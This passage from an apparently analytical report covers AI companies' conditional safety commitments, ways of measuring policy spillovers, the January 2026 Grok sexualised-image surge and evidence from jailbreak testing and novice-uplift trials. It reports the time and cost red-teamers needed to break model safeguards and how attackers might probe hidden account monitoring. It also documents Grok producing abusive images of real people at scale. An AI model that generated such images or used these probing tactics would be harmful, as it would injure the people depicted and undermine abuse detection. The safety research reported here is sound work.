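Another reason for the change, according to Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, is that companies mislead people when they make promises they won't keep. A government might decide not to regulate AI because the leading company has promised to stop at a certain threshold. If the company reaches the threshold and rewrites the promise, the public gets neither the pause nor the law. Long before then, the promise gives the company's staff a reason to decide that a new model falls just short of the threshold.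 A weaker promise that the company will keep may protect people better, and it at least shows governments that they can't rely on the company to stop.

Together, these are strong reasons not to promise an unlimited pause regardless of what rivals do, but much weaker reasons not to promise a limited one. A company with a three-month lead could promise to wait six weeks whenever it reaches a new danger threshold, whatever its rivals are doing, and give up only part of that lead.

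In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had postponed the start of training for its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The new policy has not prevented Anthropic from slowing down, but because Anthropic hadn't promised this delay, a rival could not have counted on it when deciding whether to slow down too.

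The least careful developer can set the pace only if it is close to the front. If a careful company is well ahead, its pause slows the most advanced work in the world. Anthropic accepts this in its first scenario, in which it promises to wait if it has a significant lead. The promise's practical effect depends on how readily Anthropic will conclude that it has such a lead.

### What critics say, and the replies

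One of Calvin's complaints, as summarised by thezvi, is that Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to slow down or stop when it can't show that a risk is under control. Williams and Freund of GovAI have also criticised the weaker commitments. The change gives rivals less assurance about what Anthropic will do. Under the old policy, a rival that wanted to be careful knew that Anthropic would be careful too. Now it knows only what Anthropic will do if convinced that everyone else is careful. If every company adopts the same wording, they could all be willing to cooperate but still be waiting for proof that the others will be careful.

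Anthropic's reply is that it has replaced a promise it might have broken with better information. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it believes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how the comparison affected its decision;
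- what benefit it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve the report. This makes it harder for executives to use the argument casually, but it doesn't make the argument sounder, since directors could approve five accurate reports like those in the example above.

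Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, objects that AI companies spent years resisting binding rules and now complain that their competitors aren't bound by any. He argues that if the companies had asked governments to turn their early promises into law, careless rivals would have had to keep those promises too.

Amodei cited Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 in his reply to Calvin. In November he went further and called for a federal law that would let the authorities block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. He wants states to be able to exceed the federal standard in most areas, and thezvi quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Tegmark's criticism therefore doesn't fit Anthropic's current public position very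 well. It better fits a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that later leaked. thezvi thinks the draft would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no law at all.

### Conditions that make cooperation easier

A conditional commitment would better support cooperation if outsiders could see whether its condition holds and someone outside the company checked the company's judgement. It would also help if the company kept its protection high while the facts were uncertain and told the public when it relaxed a safeguard because of a rival.

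| Feature | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable condition | Partly: it defines the capability, but judges the evidence about rivals itself | Partly: it compares public models, but names no specific event | Mostly: a rival must have released a high-risk system |
| High protection by default | Partly: its basic safeguards stay, but it promises no delay without evidence about rivals | Partly: it may accept less security than it recommends | Yes: its requirements stay until it confirms a change |
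| Public notice | Yes, in Risk Reports | None promised, though it aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks | Yes |
| Outside checking | Strongest: it requires an outside review in some cases | Optional | None required before it makes an adjustment |

As written, OpenAI's conditions are the best of the three, mainly because OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default. Suppose a company has four rivals, all of them careful, and has a 70% chance of getting strong evidence of this about each one. A promise that applies only when it has strong evidence about all four will apply 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. If the company instead keeps its safeguards unless it confirms that a rival is careless, and it wrongly confirms this about each careful rival 10% of the time, it will keep them 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. Anthropic's second scenario resembles the first rule, and OpenAI's clause resembles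 the second rule.

Anthropic does better on outside checking, and in November 2026 its definition of a highly capable model showed why this matters. The definition requires AI progress to be at least twice as fast as before, but applying it takes judgement. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the margin of error as 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could easily be above or below two. Anthropic had also revised the definition twice since February.

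In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that five days later, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and said its newest released model had probably not reached the threshold. METR's review may not have caused the announcement, since an earlier version of the filing had said Anthropic might meet the threshold imminently. Still, the review gave the public a second opinion on a question that Anthropic would otherwise have answered alone.

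Meeting the threshold probably did not commit Anthropic to a delay. The first scenario would bind it only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, which is unlikely when the leading companies are a few months apart. The second would bind it only if it had strong evidence that every such competitor can contain catastrophic risk. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks earlier because the model did not meet its safety standards. That decision was responsible, but it is not strong evidence that OpenAI can already contain the risk from its next model.

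Outside review is also automatic only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. In other cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review of all or part of a report, but that review may be private. Anthropic promises that reviewers will have no financial interest in the company and will be free to publish their disagreements. Google and OpenAI could adopt a similar rule for any decision that relies on a rival's weak safeguards. A reviewer would then have to ask whether the rival's model is equivalent and whether the rival is citing the company's own model in return.

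### Pacing the frontier as a test of reciprocity

Amodei's September 2026 essay offers a chance to see whether companies respond to one another. It proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, like the access some banks give government supervisors. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. OpenAI then pledged to host evaluators too, before any government had required it.

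OpenAI's pledge to invite in evaluators is the clearest example of reciprocity among the measures that depend on rivals. It was specific and followed soon after Anthropic's. It was also the easiest step to match, because a company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy and staff time but can still train its next model. OpenAI had another reason to invite them, since its reputation had suffered badly after the Hugging Face incident.

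The companies have been slow to deliver what they promised. Amodei reported at the end of November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi argues that neither company is providing the full access it promised, because both also want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the same tension over METR's study of Anthropic's research, which began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluators' work. He said that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", partly because the details could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping them from an evaluator who has promised confidentiality.

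In November, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successor. The wait would give human researchers time to study the new model. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research. This is about a fifth as long as the proposed legal wait, which gives a rough idea of how much longer a company will wait if its rivals must do the same.

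Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI says its new requirements are slowing its releases. Each company had its own reasons for these decisions, though they look like cooperation. OpenAI had suffered a series of incidents, and Anthropic said it was acting to meet its own higher safety standard. Better evidence of reciprocity would be a rival adopting a 14-day wait or slowing down without having had an incident.

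Some critics think even full reciprocity would not be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A waiting period would only delay such systems. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

Anthropic could make a conditional offer before any law passes. It could announce that it will wait 60 days instead of 14 as soon as OpenAI and Google agree to do the same, and that it will go back to 14 if an embedded evaluator finds that either has broken the rule. No company would have to accept the longer wait alone, and Anthropic's rivals would know what they had to do to get Anthropic to wait longer. The companies would first need an antitrust exemption like the one Amodei has asked for. They would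 also have to give the evaluators enough access to tell whether a company was using a new model to build the next one.

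## Measuring spillovers by comparison and experiment

Researchers usually test a measure by giving it to some people at random and comparing them with the rest. The comparison fails if the measure also affects the rest, as a measure with a collective benefit does by definition. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising whole groups as well as the individuals in them. Where they can't randomise, they can compare places that adopted a measure at different times.

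### Why an ordinary trial gives the wrong answer

An ordinary trial assumes that treating one person doesn't change anyone else's outcome. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference, and *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that it usually fails for infectious diseases. Internet companies have the same problem when they test a feature on some of their users. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* points out that the effect can spill over to people who interact with those users.

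*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In each, 50,000 users had a filter that hid offensive content and 50,000 did not. The second trial's filter cut views of offensive posts by 95% but had no effect on 13 other measures.

If such a filter did make its users politer, neighbours without it would read the politer comments and might become politer too, so the two halves could still look alike. The trials are therefore good evidence about the effect of giving one person a filter, but weaker evidence about the effect of giving one to everyone in a neighbourhood.

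### Randomising twice

In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out a way to measure these spillovers. Researchers divide people into groups that don't affect one another, such as distant villages, and randomly assign each group to high or low treatment coverage. Within each group, they randomly choose who gets the treatment. They can then estimate the direct, indirect, total and overall effects used in vaccine research.

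Suppose the units are online services and the treatment is a feed of shared abuse reports. The feed goes to 80% of services in high-coverage groups and 20% in low-coverage groups. The table shows hypothetical numbers of abuse cases per service per month.

| | With the feed | Without it | All services |
|---|---|---|---|
| High coverage | 4 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Low coverage | 6 | 9 | 8.4 |

In high-coverage groups, let Y(1, h) be the average harm at services with the feed, Y(0, h) the average at services without it, and Y(h) the average across all services. Y(1, l), Y(0, l) and Y(l) are the same averages in low-coverage groups.

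| Effect | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y(0, h) − Y(1, h) | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Indirect | Y(0, l) − Y(0, h) | 9 − 7 = 2 |
| Total | Y(0, l) − Y(1, h) | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Overall | Y(l) − Y(h) | 8.4 − 4.6 = 3.8 |

These effects compare two levels of coverage, so no group has to go without the feed entirely.

If displacement raised harm at unprotected services in high-coverage groups from 7 to 11, the direct effect would rise from 3 to 7, while the overall effect would fall from 3.8 to 3. An ordinary trial measures only the direct effect, so the programme would appear more effective even though it was preventing less harm overall.

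Public health researchers have used the design. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that randomly assigned villages to a "dosage" of a health programme and then chose households within them. The researchers assumed that households could influence others in their own village but not in other villages, an assumption statisticians call partial interference. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* uses the same assumption for vaccines.

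Partial interference is much harder to defend online, where an abuser can move between services in seconds. The Honduras researchers also assumed that a household was affected by the proportion of treated households in its village, not by which households those were. With online services, it matters which ones get the feed, because leaving out the largest could do far more damage than leaving out the smallest.

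### A possible trial of shared abuse reports

A programme like Lantern, with its 31 participants, could run such a trial by varying how soon services receive a new kind of report:

1. Researchers put services that attract the same abusers into eight clusters of about four, for example by language or by type of product.
2. They draw lots to choose four high-coverage clusters, where three services in four receive each report at once. In the other four clusters, one service in four does.
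3. The remaining services receive the same reports 14 days later. After six months, everyone receives them at once.

The outcome should be the number of abusive accounts active on each service. Reviewers could estimate this number by examining a random sample of accounts from every service each month, without knowing which services received reports early. Companies' own counts of closed accounts would be misleading because the reports also improve detection.

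The number of clusters matters more than the number of accounts. There are 70 ways to choose four clusters out of eight, so if the feed had no effect, all four high-coverage clusters would do better than all four of the others by chance one time in 70. With only four clusters, split two and two, the same pattern would occur by chance one time in six. The six companies that signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement are therefore too few for their own trial, and AI developers would have to join one with other online services.

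Reports that a child is in danger or that somebody is planning an attack would have to go to everyone immediately, because a 14-day delay would be indefensible. The trial could cover routine signals, such as links to fraudulent shops, and it is easiest to justify when the programme can't supply every service at once. The people whom a delay might harm would not have agreed to take part, so an independent panel should check the results as they arrive and stop the trial if the delay is clearly harming the services that wait.

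The trial will underestimate the benefit if protection spreads to low-coverage clusters. This can happen when one company owns services in two clusters, staff warn friends at other companies, or a publicised arrest deters abusers everywhere. The trial will overestimate the benefit if abusers move from high-coverage clusters to low-coverage ones. Researchers could look for such movement by checking whether the same files or payment details turn up in another cluster.

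### LoJack and other people's cars

Without a trial, researchers can compare how different places change. The difference-in-differences method estimates an effect as

(change where the measure arrived) − (change where it did not).

If car thefts fall from 1,000 to 700 in a city that adopts a measure, and from 1,000 to 900 in a similar city that doesn't, the measure's estimated effect is 200 fewer thefts. That estimate is right only if thefts would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the measure.

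*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) used comparisons of this kind to study LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has LoJack, so thieves can't avoid protected cars, and someone who buys the device doesn't make her own car less likely to be stolen than her neighbour's. A study that compared cars with and without LoJack in the same city would find no difference in theft, even if the device had halved theft for everyone.

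LoJack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and three more markets in 1990, and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. Because it spread gradually, Ayres and Levitt could compare changes in theft in places that had LoJack with changes in places that did not yet have it.

Car theft fell by 50% in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. Those figures include the effects of other changes in those cities. After allowing for such effects, Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Thefts also fell, though less sharply, in the rest of the state, where they would have risen if thieves had simply moved to the suburbs. Rates of other crimes barely changed, so a general fall in crime is unlikely to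 explain the result.

A small number of devices can deter thieves because most thefts are the work of people who steal repeatedly. If 2% of cars have a LoJack, someone who steals one car has a 2% chance of picking a protected one. If he steals 50 a year, the chance that at least one of them is protected is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas the social benefit of an extra LoJack was up to 15 times its social cost, but that buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit. Suppose a device costs $100 a year and brings society $500 of benefit. A buyer who gets a tenth of that receives $50, so she won't buy it, though society would gain $400. Insurers gave discounts to owners who installed LoJack, but Ayres and Levitt judged these far too small to correct the shortfall.

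The LoJack findings warrant caution, partly because its makers did not choose cities at random. If they chose cities where theft was unusually high, theft might have fallen somewhat even without LoJack. Economists later found another problem, which affects some studies of staggered adoption. Suppose a device cuts thefts by 20 in its first year in a city and by another 20 in its second. City A adopts it a year before City B. In B's first year, thefts fall by 20 in both cities, so a comparison of the two puts the effect at zero. Researchers can avoid this by comparing new adopters only with places that haven't adopted yet. The problem is probably modest for LoJack, because most of the country still didn't have it in 1994.

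A more important qualification comes from Mexico, where LoJack later came already fitted in certain new Ford models in some states, so thieves could work out which cars to avoid. Thefts of those cars fell by about half, but some thefts moved to unprotected cars in neighbouring states. Owners of other cars lost the protection that came from thieves not knowing which cars had the device.

### Guardrails that attackers can detect

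A chatbot's refusal is more like LoJack in Mexico, because an attacker finds out about it as soon as he asks and can try another model. Ayres and Levitt contrast LoJack with visible precautions such as deadbolts, which may push crime towards people who don't have them. Refusals could similarly push attackers towards models that don't refuse.

Account monitoring and shared abuse reports are more like LoJack's hidden transmitter. A fraudster who gets an answer doesn't know whether the company has flagged his account or warned other services. If he expects to use many accounts, even a modest chance of being caught on each may persuade him to stop altogether. These hidden measures seem more likely than refusals to protect people who use other services, though the LoJack study can't show by how much.

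Attackers can sometimes uncover hidden measures, for example by sending a dangerous request from a disposable account and seeing whether the service closes the account. A company can reveal less by closing such accounts after a random delay, but the delay also gives real attackers more time to do harm.

Deterrence also requires some publicity, since thieves had to know that LoJack existed. AI companies could announce that they monitor accounts, exchange reports and help police make arrests, but keep secret what triggers a report. That secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the monitoring works, so confidential audits would matter more. Someone planning a single attack is less like a professional car thief, who steals repeatedly, but he may send hundreds of requests while preparing, and each could expose him.

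### When one product serves everyone

If only one place adopts a measure, there may be no other place similar enough for a fair comparison. Researchers can then build a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of unaffected places. They choose weights that make the mixture's outcomes closely match those of the affected place before the change, and treat any later gap as the estimated effect.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) applies this method to sites that host sexual fakes. After new restrictions elsewhere, one site received about 103 more posts tagged "AI-generated" per week than its synthetic control. To check whether this was chance, the researchers repeated the calculation on comparison units that had not experienced the change. The real case stood out most among 51, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Users who had lost access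 to other sites may have moved to this one, but posts tagged "Fakes" did not increase, so the evidence for displacement is mixed.

State AI laws start at different times, as California's and New York's do, but such comparisons can hide a law's effect when the same chatbot serves both states. Suppose a developer adds a filter to comply with California's law, installs it everywhere, and cuts harm from 100 cases to 70 in each state. The law has prevented 60 cases, half of them in New York, but the difference-in-differences estimate is (−30) − (−30) = 0.

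Companies may also change their products before a law takes effect, so the period beforehand is a poor baseline. Comparisons are more useful when a company treats countries differently. In January 2026, X said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where this is illegal, according to DW. Researchers could compare requests from those places with requests from elsewhere. But they would have to allow for users who disguise their location, and they couldn't assume victims live in the same country as the people who abuse them.

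When a change reaches everyone at once, researchers can sometimes compare activities that it affects differently. X hid people's likes from other users on 12 June 2024. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) compares likes for accounts that people might be embarrassed to support, such as those of extremists, with likes for actors and gamers. Across 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts, it finds no relative increase in likes for the first group. Similarly, if a company changed an image filter, researchers could compare requests to undress people with requests to give them hats, but they would miss any effect the change had on both.

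### The Grok images of January 2026

Researchers call it a natural experiment when events create a contrast they could not have arranged themselves. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provided something close to one because it had much weaker limits on sexualised images of real people than most popular chatbots. X users could tag Grok's public account under a woman's photograph and ask it to put her in a bikini, and it would post the result in the same thread.

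Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample instead. Bouchaud's report for the non-profit AI Forensics, *Grok Unleashed* (2026), examined slightly earlier images. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a one-day count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

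| Source | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 from 1–7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random 20,000 from 29 December – 8 January | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December – 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Oh | Posts over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour |

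Chance error in the Center's 65% is less than one percentage point. It is proportionally larger in the Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, because the sample contained only 101 of them. The true number could plausibly be between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if the Center classified every image correctly.

Definitions matter more, because the Center counted images of people in swimwear whether or not those people had consented. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* notes that adult performers were asking Grok to undress them in their own pictures to attract attention. The 3 million images are therefore not a count of victims, but Grok almost certainly produced abusive images on an enormous scale.

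### What changed after the restrictions

On 8 January, xAI limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users and set the account to refuse sexualised images of real people. xAI says it applied the same refusals to Grok's other versions on 14 January, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

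AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. The paywall could explain a large fall in the number of images, since verified users had made only 22% of them. The new refusals better explain the fall in the share, unless paying users wanted very different pictures than other users did.

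Interest might have faded anyway, as Indicator predicted at the time. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found more than 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between late December and 11 January. There were still about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, but Grok seemed to have stopped complying. Some people may have lost interest, and others may have stopped asking because it no longer worked. But people were still asking, so the refusals probably prevented many images on X.

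The companies' own evidence is much weaker. X told the Canadian regulator that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but the regulator could not tell what total had halved. xAI supplied no figures for Grok's separate app and website. In June, the regulator concluded that the companies had still not shown that their safeguards worked.

### Whether the users went elsewhere

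Users who could no longer get these images from Grok's public account could turn to its app and website. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that both still let people create sexual content in private. At about the same time, AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. This sample may not be typical, because conversations on the app and website are private unless a user shares a link. Still, the findings cast doubt on xAI's claim to have applied the same protections everywhere.

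Users could have moved to the app and website, but nobody has published comparable counts from before and after 8 January, so the number who did is unknown.

Figures for other websites don't settle the question either. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) put visits to ten leading "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, at more than 10 million in October 2025. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 161 million visits to its own top ten between December and February, or about 54 million a month. The two lists may contain different sites, which could explain some of the apparent increase. The later total also combines the weeks before, during and after Grok's surge. Monthly visits to the same sites would be a much better test.

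Some abusers used tools that no company could filter. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 sexual fakes on the message board 4chan between 27 January and 8 March. Open models dominated, with the Stable Diffusion family producing about 42% of the images and Wan 66.5% of the videos. Because the data begin after X's restrictions, they can't show whether anyone had moved to 4chan from Grok.

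Nudify sites would also be a poor comparison group in a difference-in-differences study. If Grok drew users away from them in early January and some later returned, the sites' traffic would fall and then rise because of Grok. This is interference again, and it would make the restrictions on Grok look more effective than they were.

### What the episode implies for other companies

The scale of the surge suggests that guardrails on popular chatbots prevent a lot of casual abuse. Nudify sites were already cheap and easy to find. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. If everyone who wanted such pictures had already been getting them elsewhere, one more source would not have made so much difference. Apparently, many people who will not go looking for a specialist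 tool will abuse a stranger's photograph when it takes one reply on a website they already use.

Other chatbots also had stronger limits. In WIRED's 2026 tests, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused prompts for degrading images of celebrities, while Google's Gemini refused one but fulfilled another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Researchers told WIRED that Grok's new filters seemed to have reduced undressing, and users complained about the filters on forums. These complaints are useful evidence because people who could easily get the same pictures elsewhere would have less reason to object.

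But weak guardrails were only one cause of the surge. Grok's public account had been able to edit images since about April 2025, but use rose sharply only after X added an "Edit Image" button in late December and Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini on the 31st. Grok also posted the pictures where the victim and her followers could see them, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that public humiliation was a common motive. If ChatGPT dropped its limits, the resulting abuse might be less widespread, or it might only be harder to see.

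The episode can't show how many images the other companies' guardrails prevented, because none of those companies removed its guardrails. It also doesn't show that an agreement between companies was responsible for those guardrails. xAI had itself signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which AI Forensics says commits it to identifying risks from non-consensual intimate images, and the companies with stronger filters may have built them for their own reasons.

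Grok is also a poor guide to how well guardrails stop more determined people. The 4chan users who ran their own models had already gone to more trouble than most people on X, and someone planning a biological attack would probably go to much more.

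## Judging measures against harms too rare to count

Researchers could study the restrictions on Grok because it produced millions of abusive images. Biological attacks are so rare that, even if a guardrail halved the risk, it could take centuries to detect the fall in attacks. Governments and companies therefore rely on five kinds of indirect evidence: the effort experts need to defeat a safeguard, trials of how much a model helps novices, reports of incidents and near misses, modelling of the remaining risk, and contribution analysis, which tests each link between a measure and the harm it is meant to reduce. This evidence doesn't measure catastrophic harm directly, so any claim about that harm also depends on an assumption.

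### How long experts need to defeat a safeguard

Experts at Britain's AI Security Institute, posing as attackers, took ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak a later one. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they could use a publicly known flaw against the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second. In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that they had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

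If attackers have limited skill and patience, a safeguard that takes longer to break suggests less harm. Suppose that of every 100 people who want dangerous help, 90 give up within ten minutes, nine more give up within five hours, and one keeps going for weeks. A safeguard that lasts ten minutes stops 90, and one that lasts seven hours stops 99. But if the last person is the only one who could carry out an attack, the extra hours have hardly reduced the danger.

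The roughly fortyfold difference between the two models also doesn't show an industry-wide trend, because it compares only two systems on biological misuse, which companies defend unusually well. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The six-hour result for hacking advice therefore doesn't show that safeguards got worse after the seven-hour result.

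Differences between companies are just as large. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a broadly effective jailbreak at about $58 for one leading model and $278 for another. On two others, the same search cost more than $14,200 without finding one. The lowest of these costs matters most to an attacker who can choose among all four models.

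The AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and the answers its experts obtained were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. It also warns that whether a model answers may be a poor guide to risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. A trial with novices can test whether the answers help them.

### How much models help novices in a laboratory

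Researchers call the extra ability that people gain from a model "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All had internet access, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

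Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference, but the trial could also have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

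They later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with a model as without one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have lowered people's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with models did tend to get further before they failed, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

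Applying these results to terrorism requires assuming that the participants resemble real attackers. The trial may overstate the danger because it supplied a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the participants were novices with four hours of training in using the models, and much more capable models have appeared since, so the trial may also understate the danger. Tests of written plans can give a very different impression. In the AI Security Institute's research, the odds that non-experts would write a feasible laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone.

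The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell such models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. That is a reason for caution, but Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and the people judging the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The trial measured the hazard from unprotected models and not the benefit of guardrails, because the models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. It can still suggest an upper limit on that benefit. If models make success 1.42 times as likely, guardrails that denied novices all of this help would prevent

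0.42 ÷ 1.42 = 30%

of successes. At the top of the interval they would prevent 62%, and at the bottom they would prevent none. To measure what guardrails actually achieve, researchers would need a third group that used the same models with their filters on. To measure the benefit of a shared guardrail, they would also need a group that could turn to the models of developers that had not adopted it.

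### Incidents, near misses and aviation's example

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington after its crew misunderstood their instructions. All 92 people on board died (Hooey 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*). About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976, the American government set up a confidential reporting system so that reports of near misses could help protect everyone else.

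AI developers in California and the European Union now have duties to report serious incidents, but the arrangements are very different.

| | Aviation's confidential system | AI incident rules in California and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, voluntarily | Mainly the developer, as a duty |
| What they report | Any situation that they think compromised safety | Incidents above a threshold of seriousness |
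| Who receives the report | NASA, which does not regulate airlines | A state emergency agency in California, and the AI Office in the EU |
| Protection | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Some protection for employees who raise concerns, but no comparable immunity for those who report |

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, says it pays for the system and NASA runs it. This separation helps people trust that a report won't reach the officials who could punish them. The Transportation Research Board's *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting* counted more than 470,000 reports in the first 23 years without a breach of confidentiality. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* says the protection excludes crimes, deliberately unsafe acts and accidents. It also says the main advantage of asking the people involved is that they can often explain why something went wrong.

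A similar system for AI could have helped with Irregular's faulty tests. An engineer who noticed an open internet connection could have warned every other testing firm without exposing her employer to a penalty. Confidentiality would be harder to keep, though, because there are few frontier developers and details of an unreleased model might identify one. The system would also help less with deliberate misuse, because attackers wouldn't report their own actions.

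Near misses are evidence about disasters only if the two have similar causes. A company might fix a hundred minor privacy leaks without reducing the risk that its model helps someone build a weapon. Public lists such as the AI Incident Database also depend on what journalists choose to cover, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

A count of incidents also can't give a rate without a measure of exposure, the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) treats fatal accidents per unit of air travel as the most important measure of aviation safety. Confidential reports can't provide such a rate because nobody knows what share of incidents people choose to report.

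For AI, even the choice of how to measure exposure can change the answer. Suppose a company's recorded incidents rise from 40 to 60 in a year, with the same standard of detection.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 60 |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Incidents per billion conversations | 40 | 20 |
| Hours of work by AI agents | 100 million | 120 million |
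| Incidents per million agent hours | 0.4 | 0.5 |

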